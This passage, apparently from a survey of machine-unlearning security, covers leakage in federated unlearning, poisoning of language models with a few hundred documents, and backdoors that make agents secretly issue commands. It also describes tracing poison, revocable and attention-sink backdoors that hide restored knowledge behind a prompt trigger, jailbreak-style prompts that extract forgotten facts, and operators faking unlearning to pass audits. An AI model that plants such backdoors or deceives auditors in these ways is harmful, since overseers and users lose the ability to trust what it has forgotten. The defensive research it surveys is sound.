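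With 512 features and ten classes, the attacker needs at least 52 such probes before the deletion and 52 after it, and no other client may change the model during either series. When the server published its classifier at high precision, Quan and Montana recovered the label of every deleted sample they tested. Lower precision sharply reduced what they could recover about small deletions. Checking who owns a record would stop the attacker from resubmitting the deleted data, but the attacker could still learn about that data through valid additions of its own.

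A client may have a motive for this. Sheng, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retaliatory Attacks Against Federated Unlearning via Data Leakage* that deleting one client's data takes up the other clients' time and computation. Their attacker reconstructs the deleted data from changes in the model, then uses it either to obstruct the unlearning or to make the model perform badly on that data.

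### The history and the promise of privacy

Many clients join a federated system because their data will stay private, and storing a history of their updates weakens that privacy. According to *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023), a malicious server that has one client's model and the global model can reconstruct the client's images pixel by pixel or its texts word by word. But *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (2024) says it is generally considered safe to send plain updates computed on batches of more than 32 items. That judgement concerns single updates, whereas UnlearnGuard keeps thousands from each client, and an attacker who broke into the server would get all of them.

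*Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (Zhou and Zhu, 2025) shows that a server can follow the protocol and still infer features or labels of the forgotten data by recording each change during unlearning. A client that asks for deletion may therefore reveal more about its data than it did by taking part in training.

Secure aggregation would protect the clients by hiding individual updates. Suppose three clients have updates of 2, 5 and 3. They agree on secret masks of 7, −4 and −3, which sum to zero, add them to their updates and send 9, 1 and 0. The server can compute the correct total of 10 but none of the three original values. Without those values, it cannot take a median, detect that one client's update is unusually large or keep a history for each client. The ordinary forms of UnlearnGuard, FedEraser and Chen's defence all need the individual updates that secure aggregation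 hides. *Guaranteeing Data Privacy in Federated Unlearning with Dynamic User Participation* (2024) explores a compromise in which secure aggregation works within clusters of clients.

Another option is to store less. In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) keep only a short window of the malicious clients' updates, and report that recovery on three datasets was comparable to retraining. This spares the honest clients, but the operator has to know which clients are malicious. In *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Yin, Yao and colleagues (2026) replace full updates with random seeds and a few numbers from which the server can rebuild them. Unlearning took up to 56.1% less time than repeating the training, but they acknowledge that such numbers can still leak information.

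An operator that keeps a full history of client updates should at least tell clients before they join, encrypt the history and set a date for destroying it. It also has to decide what happens to a client's stored updates when that client leaves. If someone could reconstruct personal data from those updates, deletion is hardly complete while they remain on the server.

### Larger models in 2026

The published tests of BadUnlearn, FedMUA and BadFU used fairly small classifiers. Language models would need far more storage for the training history. UnlearnGuard's history took up to 200 gigabytes for a small digit classifier. With 100 clients, 2,000 rounds and two bytes per number, a full history for a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 3,200 terabytes. If the clients trained only a LoRA adapter with 40 million added parameters, it would still take 16 terabytes.

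Recent methods don't need the history because they use a single round. In *FIRM* (Shah, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), some clients train adapters that make the model forget a subject, others train adapters that preserve knowledge, and the server merges them. In one test, six clients contributed to making a 7-billion-parameter model forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Accuracy fell from 63.1% to 42.4% on the biology questions and from 54.5% to 48.3% on general knowledge.

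Unlearning can ruin a model in this setting even when every client is honest. The earlier method in *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2025) adds up the contributions for different subjects. When Shah and colleagues reimplemented it and raised the number of subjects from one to three, general-knowledge accuracy fell from 54.2% to 24.0%, about the level of guessing. FIRM uses weighted averages instead, and its accuracy fell from 52.7% to 39.1%. Clients supply the weights by reporting how important each parameter is to their own data, so a hostile client could misreport them to gain influence over chosen parameters. Shah and colleagues assume that clients follow the protocol, and leave false weights and poisoned adapters as open problems.

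That assumption may not hold for long in practice. In *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), 20% malicious clients were enough to make a jointly trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters produce markedly more harmful content. The same experiments suggest that detection may be possible, because honest and malicious adapter updates formed separable groups, so the server could filter out the malicious ones before merging. A forgetting adapter might be harder to judge this way, since even an honest one is supposed to damage part of what the model knows.

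## Finding and removing poison that is already in the model

An operator that suspects someone has poisoned its training data may start a deletion without any request. It then has to find the poisoned records itself. If it deletes clean data by mistake, the model loses useful knowledge and the operator may accuse an innocent supplier. If it misses poison, the backdoor may remain even after full retraining.

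Precision and recall measure these errors. Precision is the share of flagged items that are poison, and recall is the share of the poison that the operator has flagged.

### How little poison is enough

Earlier work usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large language models hard to poison because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary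 text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often a trigger made Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests.

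The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make an AI agent secretly issue commands to other software. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows pretraining. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

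Getting 250 documents into a training set seems feasible. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training data. An attacker would need to comment on about $250/0.0013 \approx 192{,}000$ pages, which automated tools can do.

Searching the training data for so few documents is difficult. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents at 1,000 tokens each. A detector that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would raise 260,000 false alarms and find at most 250 poisoned documents. An operator has a better chance if it has already seen the backdoor work and can start from a bad output.

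### Tracing a bad output to its source

Influence functions can score a deletion request before the operator carries it out. They can also estimate how much each training item contributed to a wrong answer from the model. A high score for an item means that the wrong answer would have been less likely without it.

These scores are unreliable for neural networks. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) used them in *Poison Forensics* to trace a simple backdoor on CIFAR-10, and both precision and recall were below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Shan and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to the fact that a backdoor needs many poisoned items, each of which contributes too little to stand out.

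Their own method therefore looks for groups of items and clears the innocent ones:

1. For each training item, the operator calculates how the parameters of the model's last layer would change if it learned to give every class equal probability for that item.
2. It divides the items into two clusters according to these changes.
3. For each cluster, it fine-tunes a copy of the model to give equal probabilities on that cluster and correct answers on the rest of the data. This imitates unlearning the cluster.
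4. If the copy is at least as confident in the bad output as the original model was, the operator clears the cluster. It then divides the remaining items again, and stops when it can clear nothing more.

In the backdoor tests with altered labels, this took at most four rounds. The table shows some of the results, averaged over 1,000 bad outputs for each attack.

| Attack and dataset | Precision | Recall | Time |
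|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 min |
| BadNet, ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 min |
| Glasses as a trigger, face photographs | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 min |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 min |
| Backdoor in a malware detector | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 min |

BadNet puts a small patch on some images and changes their labels. Witches' Brew leaves the labels correct and matches gradients, like the camouflage attack of Di and colleagues.

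In the BadNet test on CIFAR-10, the attacker poisoned 5,000 of the 50,000 images. The method found about 4,945 of them, missed 55 and wrongly flagged about 25 clean ones. The missed items may contribute little to the attack. In the test with glasses, Shan and colleagues repeated the attack without the poisoned items their method had missed, and its success rate fell by 0.08%. Removing the same number of poisoned items at random lowered it by 1.02%.

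In the backdoor tests on images, the attacker controls a tenth of the data. These results are weak evidence about a case with 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions, where the poison would form a tiny cluster.

### How an attacker can shift the blame

An attacker can exploit each step of this method to protect the poison or incriminate clean data. The attacker could design poison that affects the last layer in a similar way to a competitor's records, so that both fall into the same cluster. The attacker could also plant two separate groups of poison, each large enough to maintain the backdoor alone. When the operator tests either group, the other keeps the bad output in place, so the operator may conclude that both are clean.

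Shan and colleagues tried four countermeasures against the method, and the most effective lowered its precision and recall by less than 4%. That is encouraging, but the attackers who matter most know the method and have time to experiment with it, so they may find stronger countermeasures.

An attacker can also mislead the operator without any poison, by altering inputs so that a clean model gives wrong answers. Ordinary inaccuracy can cause wrong answers too. If an operator assumes that poison caused such an error, it will search for the cause among harmless records. Shan and colleagues discuss how to tell these cases apart but leave a full study to others.

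Even a correct trace leads only to a record, which may not identify the attacker. If the attacker broke into a supplier's server and replaced its files, the contributor records will point to the supplier. Shan and colleagues therefore treat the result as a lead to either a dishonest source or a weak point in the collection process.

The server in federated learning has no records to trace, so *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia et al.) looks for the responsible clients instead, also starting from a misclassified input.

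### Delta-Influence

*Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the influence function but measures how its scores change when an image is altered. The operator needs one image that the backdoor has affected. The operator gives this image a random label, blurs, rotates or recolours it, and recalculates the influence of every training item, then repeats the process with many different alterations. Poisoned items supported the link between the trigger and the wrong label, so their scores should fall each time, while the scores of clean items show no steady trend. The operator flags an item if its score falls below a threshold in nearly all trials.

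Li and colleagues poisoned 500 images in CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-100, they poisoned 350 for BadNet and 125 for the other attacks. The frequency trigger in the table is a faint pattern spread over the whole image. The last column can be calculated approximately from the others.

| Dataset and attack | Recall | Precision | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 100% | 13.3% | 3,260 |
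| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 19.4% | 3.3% | 2,840 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 99.1% | 17.6% | 2,320 |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 100% | 2.9% | 4,190 |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 62.4% | 2.1% | 3,640 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 96.9% | 37.3% | 570 |

In all six cases, most of the flagged images were clean. After the operator deleted every flagged image and retrained the model, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six cases, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly fell. The best of the five older detectors achieved this in only three cases. Low precision is therefore tolerable when the operator has plenty of data and only wants to repair the model, but flags this imprecise are not grounds for accusing anyone.

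The precision is far lower than in *Poison Forensics*, partly because poison was rarer. Li and colleagues did not compare the two methods directly.

Surprisingly, Li and colleagues stopped the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10 by finding and deleting only a fifth of the poisoned images. When they deleted the other four-fifths instead, the attack still worked every time. They conclude that only a few of the poisoned images make the attack work. However, the first deletion also removed about 2,840 clean images that the second did not, and some of those may have supported the wrong answer too.

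An operator who has seen several images affected by the backdoor can trace it more precisely. On Imagenette, precision for BadNet rose from 49.0% with one affected image to 66.7% with five, and ten gave little improvement over five. Tracing from a known poisoned training image instead of a bad output was unreliable. On CIFAR-10, that approach found only 8.4% of the Witches' Brew images, and the attack still succeeded every time after retraining.

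### Removing poison when all of it is known

If tracing has identified all the poison, the operator can remove the attack by retraining without it, but that takes a full training run. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested whether eight approximate unlearning methods could do the same job with at most a tenth of the computation. The test models were a CIFAR-10 image classifier and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 language model fine-tuned to judge film reviews.

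The experiments use four kinds of poison. Targeted poison makes the image classifier mislabel chosen images, and a backdoor makes GPT-2 misjudge reviews that contain a trigger word. Indiscriminate poison lowers overall accuracy. Gaussian poison adds harmless random noise to some training examples. This noise leaves a measurable trace in the model if unlearning is incomplete.

No method removed every kind of poison. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the operator unlearned 1,250 indiscriminately poisoned images (2.5% of the training data) using a tenth of the original number of training passes.

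| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No unlearning | 69.6% |
| Continued training on the retained data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 84.2% |
| Continued training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining of the last layers only | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, with or without training on retained data | 10.0% |
| Continued training with added noise | 10.0% |
| Full retraining | 89.2% |

Continuing to train on the retained data came closest to full retraining. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB failed completely against this attack, but their figures show that it recovered most of the lost accuracy. Five of the approximate methods, including both versions of gradient ascent, made the poisoned model worse.

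Continued training was much less effective against targeted and Gaussian poison, even when accuracy on ordinary images looked good. Gradient ascent weakened targeted poison in the image classifier but not the backdoor in GPT-2. An operator therefore cannot choose a method based on how well it worked against a different attack or on a different type of model.

Other studies also report mixed results. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), an attack that swapped labels lowered a model's accuracy by about 10%, and correcting those labels repaired the model. *MUBox* (2025) also assumes that the operator knows every poisoned sample, and finds that the success of removal varies greatly with the attack and its settings. For swapped labels, it recommends a method that continues training while pushing many parameters towards zero.

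### Why continued training leaves poison behind

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poison moves a model's parameters further than the same amount of clean data does, so undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. Poison may also move the parameters in a direction that clean data does not affect.

A constructed example with two parameters shows the second effect. Suppose the loss on clean data is $\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2$, which does not depend on $w_2$. Training from $(0,0)$ on clean data alone ends at $(1,0)$. If the poison has pushed $w_2$ to 3, the model is at $(1,3)$, where the gradient on clean data is

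$$\big(w_1 - 1,\; 0\big) = (0,0).$$

However long the operator continues training, $w_2$ stays at 3. Retraining works because it starts again from $(0,0)$. Without retraining, the operator would have to use the gradients of the poison itself, as gradient ascent does, and risk pushing too far.

The evidence for both explanations comes from linear and logistic regression, which Pawelczyk and colleagues ran on features from an image network. Deep networks plausibly behave similarly, but their parameters interact, so clean data may reach more directions than in the example.

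Studies disagree somewhat about how well continued training removes poison. Li and colleagues found that, once Delta-Influence had flagged the data, continued training removed the poison about as well as retraining. However, they also deleted thousands of clean images. The other study's 10% limit on computation may have been too strict.

### When part of the poison is unknown

A complete list is an optimistic assumption. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, study an operator that has inspected a random sample of its data and found some of the poison. They call the task corrective unlearning. If $S_m$ is all the manipulated data and $S_f$ the part that the operator has identified, the difficulty depends on

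$$\alpha = \frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}.$$

In one test, researchers added a patch of white pixels to 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training data, and labelled them all as the same class. Retraining without the identified images brought no improvement until the operator had identified at least 80% of the poisoned images, leaving no more than 100 in the training data. The pattern was similar when the attacker poisoned only 0.2% of the data.

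The results for language models suggest the same difficulty. If an attacker plants 500 gibberish documents and the operator finds and removes half, the remaining 250 are enough to poison the retrained model, so the operator would have paid for a new training run and still have the backdoor.

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), an approximate method, did better than retraining. It compares each parameter's importance for the forget set with its importance for the retained data. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the operator shrinks the parameter, and higher ratios lead to more shrinking. SSD removed the backdoor when the operator knew only 10% of the poison. All the poisoned images rely on the same link between the white patch and the wrong class, so weakening the parameters that store this link also disables the poison the operator hasn't found.

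However, the repair lowered accuracy on unaffected images by about nine percentage points on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100. SSD also failed completely in another test, where half of the cat and dog images had each other's labels. Goel and colleagues found that the backdoor depended on a few parameters with extreme importance ratios, some around 800. No ratio in the cat and dog test reached 200, so there was no small set of parameters to shrink. Retraining worked better in that test, and its results improved steadily as the operator identified more of the wrong labels.

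Schoepf's method, Potion, is a version of SSD that is less sensitive to outliers. It reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41% while removing more of the poison. This makes it a better starting point than plain retraining when an operator suspects a simple trigger and has found only some of the poisoned data.

Wrongly flagged data also causes problems for these methods. When Li and colleagues applied SSD and SCRUB to the sets that Delta-Influence had flagged, both removed the poison but lowered accuracy considerably, because the sets included thousands of clean images that the methods treated as poison. Retraining tolerates such errors but requires finding nearly all of the influential poison, whereas SSD can work with little of the poison if few clean images are flagged. SSD or Potion is therefore worth considering for an operator with a small hand-checked sample, and retraining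 is the better choice, if possible, for one with a long automatically generated list.

Goel and colleagues assume that the identified poison is a random sample of all the poison, and they did not test attackers who anticipate the repair. An attacker could plant one conspicuous trigger for the operator to find and another that uses different parameters. Removing the conspicuous one would give the operator false confidence that the model is clean.

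An operator that cannot remove a backdoor can try to stop it from doing harm. *SilentCall* recommends a series of checks on each command that an agent issues. In a test with 10,007 commands, the checks caught every malicious one and raised false alarms on 1.73% of the others. They took about half a second per command on average. The poison stays in the model, so the protection lasts only as long as the checks run.

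### Backdoors that the attacker removes

An attacker may also want the poison removed. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, describe an attacker who uses a backdoor and then has the operator unlearn it, so that a later inspection of the model finds little. They call this a revocable backdoor. It is the opposite of camouflaged poisoning, in which unlearning activates the backdoor.

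The attacker contributes correctly labelled images with a faint trigger. To make the backdoor easy to remove, the attacker first trains a small network $G$ that adds the trigger to an image. This happens on a substitute model, on which the attacker simulates both the poisoning and the later deletion. The main part of the objective is

$$\min_G\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_b(G(x)),\, y_t\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(f_u(G(x)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

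The poisoned model $f_b$ should give triggered images the attacker's chosen label $y_t$, and the unlearned model $f_u$ should give them their true label $y$. Two more terms keep the trigger faint and prevent it from misleading a model that has never seen the poison.

These goals conflict because a stronger backdoor is harder to remove. When the gradients of the two terms oppose each other, the attacker subtracts part of the conflicting component from one of them. In one test, the trigger still worked 25.1% of the time after unlearning when the attacker used both this correction and a fixed choice of images, compared with 68.6% when the attacker used neither.

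On CIFAR-10, the attacker poisoned 2,500 images and later requested the deletion of 250. The operator used one of two approximate methods, either a simple one that takes a few gradient steps or a more thorough one called UnrollSGD. COMBAT, in the last row, is an ordinary backdoor that was not designed to be removable.

| Trigger prepared for | Success before deletion | Success after simple unlearning | Success after UnrollSGD |
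|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unlearning | 98.4% | 25.1% | 4.4% |
| UnrollSGD | 97.3% | 12.9% | 0.1% |
| Neither (COMBAT) | 98.5% | 46.0% | 17.6% |

The unlearning methods also removed much of the ordinary backdoor, so the special trigger accounts for only part of the effect. With the special triggers, deletion also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from about 94% to 90–91% after simple unlearning and to 83% after UnrollSGD. An operator that tests the new model would notice an 11-point loss, but might blame the unlearning method rather than the requester.

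The attack also leaves most of its evidence in the training data, where 2,250 of the 2,500 poisoned images, or 4.5% of the training set, remain after the deletion. Song and colleagues did not test retraining, but a model retrained on the remaining data would probably have a strong backdoor again. When the attacker poisoned only 3% of the data, the trigger worked 89.9% of the time before any deletion. The attacker could avoid leaving this evidence by requesting the deletion of all 2,500 images, but that request would cover half of one class and be much easier to notice.

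### What to keep before deleting

Both tracing methods need the exact input and output that revealed the problem, the model's parameters when it produced that output, and the full training data with the labels used in training. *Poison Forensics* also needs the training procedure, because it fine-tunes copies of the model with the original settings. An operator that deletes suspicious data and overwrites the old model destroys most of the evidence it would need if the backdoor reappeared or a supplier disputed an accusation of poisoning.

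When the operator starts the deletion itself, it can move the suspected items to restricted storage and exclude them from training. It should also save the old model, the influence scores or clusters, the thresholds, and the list of items it cleared, since an attacker may have hidden poison among those. If the model later produces a second bad output, the operator can use these records to find which items it misjudged.

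The operator can then use the contributor records to judge each supplier by all of its items together. In the frequency-trigger test on CIFAR-100, Delta-Influence flagged all of the poison and about 8.4% of the clean images. If the false alarms were spread evenly, an honest supplier of 100 images would have about eight flagged, while an account containing 100 poisoned images would have all of them flagged. This comparison is much stronger evidence than any single flag, because 97% of the flagged images were clean. It would wrongly implicate an honest supplier who had provided most of one class of images if the false alarms fell mostly on that class, and it could miss an attacker who used many accounts.

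The operator has less freedom with requests from contributors, because it cannot keep personal data indefinitely in case the requester is an attacker. Before deleting anything, however, it could use the time the GDPR allows for a response to search the current model for backdoors and trace any recent unexplained errors. If the requested items contributed heavily to one of those errors, the operator has a specific reason to examine the rest of the account, and it may be able to rely on the exception for legal claims to preserve evidence. Otherwise, it should delete the data and keep only what it needs to show that it handled the request properly.

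To find a revocable backdoor, the operator can also run recently logged inputs through the model from before the deletion and the model from after it, then look for answers that changed. If the attacker used the trigger during the logged period, the triggered inputs should be among them, because the old model gives the attacker's label and the new one gives the true label. Approximate unlearning changes other answers too, so the operator should look for many answers that changed from the same label. Nobody appears to have tested this check, and it works only if the logs reach back to the attack. Logs also contain personal data, so the operator has to delete them after a set time, and an attacker could wait until then before requesting unlearning.

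## Testing the unlearned model before release

After a deletion, an operator still has to test both whether the requested material is gone and whether everything else is intact, because a model can easily pass one test and fail the other. 王 (2026), in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, reports an extreme case from researchers at Hefei University of Technology. After unlearning, a model that reads pictures and text answered a question about a person's home city by repeating a single word, and gave the same word when asked about the colour of someone's hair in a photograph. It revealed nothing private, so it would have scored extremely well on a test that counted only leaked facts. The researchers therefore graded three sets of questions separately, on people to forget, people to remember and details visible in the photographs, and also scored whether the answers made sense.

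### What the usual tests measure

Most evaluations compare accuracy on several sets of data, and many also use membership inference. The table shows the expected results for a classifier that has unlearned randomly chosen records.

| Test | Expected result after good unlearning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the forget set | About the same as on new data | Knowledge that plain questions do not bring out |
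| Accuracy on retained data | Close to the level before deletion | Damage to a few classes or entities |
| Accuracy on held-out data | Close to the level before deletion | The same damage, and any backdoor |
| Membership inference | No better than guessing | A few records that the model still remembers well |

Suppose an operator deletes 1,000 records. The membership test is right about 50% of the time for 980 of them and 95% of the time for the other 20. Its overall accuracy is 50.9%, which is close to chance, even though those 20 records are still easy to detect. An operator can reduce the risk of missing such records by reporting separate results for the ones the model had memorised most strongly before the deletion.

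Xue and colleagues cite evidence that a model can pass one verification method and fail another. An operator should therefore choose its tests before seeing any results.

### Damage that an average hides

Suppose a language model knows about 10,000 entities and a hostile request has damaged its knowledge of ten. The operator tests a random sample of 300. The chance that the sample includes at least one damaged entity is

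$$1 - \binom{9990}{300}\Big/\binom{10000}{300} \;\approx\; 1 - 0.97^{10} \;\approx\; 26\%.$$

To raise that chance to 95%, the operator would have to test about 2,600 entities. The operator might still overlook the damage. If the model normally gets 15% of entities wrong, a sample of 300 contains about 45 errors, and one more would not stand out. Comparing the model's answers to the same questions before and after the deletion helps because it shows which answers changed.

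Targeted tests are more efficient. For an image classifier, the operator can report accuracy for each class. This would have exposed the attack by Hu and colleagues, which stopped the model from recognising pictures of apples but barely changed its overall accuracy. For a language model, the operator can ask about every protected entity, starting with those whose representations overlap most with the deleted ones. The operator can also repeat ordinary questions with common words such as "please" or "then" added at the start, since the attack on common words barely affected questions without them.

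Ready-made benchmarks are a poor way to test an unlearned model. Ko and colleagues found that unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to up to 98.7% of their test cases, all of which the original model could answer.

Testing many groups separately produces false alarms. With 100 classes and a 1% chance of a false alarm in each, the operator has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if the results are independent. The operator needs to know how much each class normally varies after a deletion, which it can measure with control deletions.

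### Recovering forgotten answers with different prompts

A model may withhold an answer when asked in the benchmark's wording but give it when asked another way. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) examined this in the Microsoft Research study *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* by applying six unlearning methods to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned about TOFU's fictitious authors.

Two of the methods work through the prompt and leave the model's parameters unchanged. Gupta and colleagues scored them by forget quality, which measures how closely a model's behaviour on the forgotten authors resembles that of a model that never saw them. The two methods scored 0.27 and 0.41 out of 1 when there were two authors to forget, but both scored below 0.01 when there were twenty. The researchers therefore attacked only the four methods that change parameters, using 40 questions about two authors.

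A separate language model generated the attacking prompts in eight styles, such as playing a role or pretending that content filters were off, and rewrote those that failed. Another model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed. A score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

| Method | Forget quality | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
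| SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also rewards plausible false answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU, which redirects the model's internal representations | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

These rates probably overstate how much the models still knew. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and reached a different verdict from the automatic judge on three. In one, the model answered that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist. They were actually a florist and a game developer, but the judge gave the response 0.739. Another response gave the correct answer and scored only 0.190.

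The comparison with the model before unlearning does not show how many successes were real, because a model never trained on the authors might also invent plausible parents and receive high scores. The study reports no attack rate for such a model. Fairly direct questions succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, so part of the gap may come from the difference between forget quality and the judge's scores rather than from clever prompting. Still, some answers match the reference word for word, which shows that a model with near-perfect forget quality can leak real information.

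Translating the questions into seven other languages exposed far less. Of 1,116 responses, 33 (2.95%) counted as leaks. That test measured word overlap with the reference answer, so it could miss correct answers that were worded differently.

Any recovery test needs a control. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that one common type of attack, which feeds the model optimised numbers instead of words, can make it produce any information. For similar reasons, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) proposes that tests inject as little information as possible. One untested suggestion for an operator without a retrained model to compare against is to run the same attack on questions about newly invented people, with invented reference answers. The success rate would show how often the judge mistakes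 a guess for a leak.

The operator should also ask each question many times. *Leak@k* finds that models which seem to have forgotten material when they give only their most likely answer often reveal it under ordinary random sampling. If each answer has a 2% chance of leaking a fact, the chance that at least one of 64 independent answers leaks it is $1-0.98^{64} \approx 73\%$. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a forgotten fact may persist through correlated information, so related questions are worth asking too.

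### The attention-sink backdoor

These prompts are unlikely to uncover a secret trigger. In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built models that appear to have forgotten until a prompt starts with a chosen phrase. In their scenario, the attacker performs the unlearning. This could be a company that publishes an open-weight model and claims to have removed dangerous knowledge from it.

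The attacker makes a poisoned copy $D_p$ of a tenth of the forget set, with "current year: 2025" in front of each question and the correct answer left in place. It then minimises

$$\ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \gamma\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r \cup D_p).$$

The first term makes the model forget $D_f$ as usual. The second normally preserves only the retained data $D_r$, but here it also preserves the correct answers to questions that contain the trigger. Therefore, someone who only submits a forget set could not carry out this attack, because the poisoned copies must also be included in the second term.

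The position of the trigger is crucial. When a language model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines its influence. The first few tokens, called attention sinks, usually receive very large weights whatever they mean, so a trigger at the start of the prompt can influence everything that follows. Shang and colleagues strengthened this effect with a third loss term, which adjusts the size of the signals from the first eight tokens. The term keeps these signals close to those of an honestly unlearned model when the trigger is absent, and close to those of the original model when it is present.

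The next table gives scores without the trigger, then with it. The book columns measure how much of the Harry Potter books a 7-billion-parameter model could reproduce and how well it answered questions about them. The last column gives a different model of the same size's accuracy on hazardous biology questions, where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Book passages | Questions about the books | Hazardous biology |
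|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7 / 99.7 | 45.8 / 46.3 | 67.1 / 65.6 |
| Honest NPO | 0.0 / 0.0 | 23.9 / 23.9 | 22.8 / 26.5 |
| NPO with backdoor | 0.0 / 90.7 | 24.4 / 55.5 | 29.1 / 38.7 |
| Honest RMU | 6.2 / 6.2 | 18.7 / 18.7 | 30.5 / 31.6 |
| RMU with backdoor | 10.9 / 67.3 | 27.5 / 44.8 | 31.6 / 58.1 |

When tested on the books, the backdoored NPO model was almost indistinguishable from the honestly unlearned one until the trigger appeared. The backdoored RMU model leaked noticeably more than its honestly unlearned counterpart even without the trigger, so an auditor who had both could have become suspicious. On a set of news articles, the RMU backdoor hardly worked. The trigger raised the backdoored model's score for reproducing passages from 22.7 to 33.6, still below the 34.1 of an honestly unlearned model.

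Five exclamation marks and the phrase "step-by-step" also worked as triggers at the start of a prompt. No trigger restored more than 2.5% of the passages when placed in the middle or at the end. An auditor can therefore focus on the start of the prompt, but there are far too many possible phrases to test them all.

When Shang and colleagues blocked attention to the first eight tokens, the model's score for reproducing passages with the trigger fell from 90.7 to 0.1. But its score on questions with the trigger fell only from 55.5 to 40.8, and its score without the trigger rose from 24.4 to 32.9, which means the unlearning worked less well. These results are good evidence of how the backdoor works, but blocking attention is not yet a usable defence. An operator that does its own unlearning, with a retain set it has checked, is much better protected than one that pays a contractor or downloads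 a model described as unlearned.

### Faked answers and tests of internal representations

A dishonest operator can satisfy an auditor without unlearning anything. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) describes two ways to do this with an image classifier. If the request covers a whole class, the operator retrains only the last layer, so the model appears unable to identify that class even though its earlier layers retain what they learned about it. If the request covers individual pictures, the operator keeps a list of them. When an auditor submits one, the service returns stored probabilities from another picture of the same class that was never in the training set.

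Zhou and colleagues tested these tricks against three verifiers that examine a model's outputs, using accuracy, membership inference and differences in predicted probabilities. The tricks succeeded in 97.0% of tests for whole classes and 97.7% for individual pictures. The simple list matches only exact copies, so an auditor could probably bypass it by recompressing each picture, but an operator could respond with a looser match.

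Their alternative, RUV, compares the representations inside the original and unlearned models. The auditor runs both models on the deleted items and on an equal number of retained ones, and measures four kinds of change for each item:

- which internal units respond to it;
- how far its representation has moved;
- whether its nearest neighbours are still the same;
- whether it still lies close to other examples of its class.

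For each measure $j$, the auditor averages the standardised change $S_j$ over both groups and takes the difference:

$$G_j = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{deleted}} S_j - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{retained}} S_j.$$

Subtracting the retained group removes changes that affect the whole model. The auditor then shuffles the labels "deleted" and "retained" many times to see how large each difference can be by chance. It accepts the deletion only if at least two of the four standardised differences exceed the threshold from the shuffled data.

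RUV confirmed 98.9% of real class deletions and 94.9% of real deletions of individual pictures, and rejected more than 99% of the fake ones. In a separate test, accuracy fell to 84.2% and 77.4% without the retained group.

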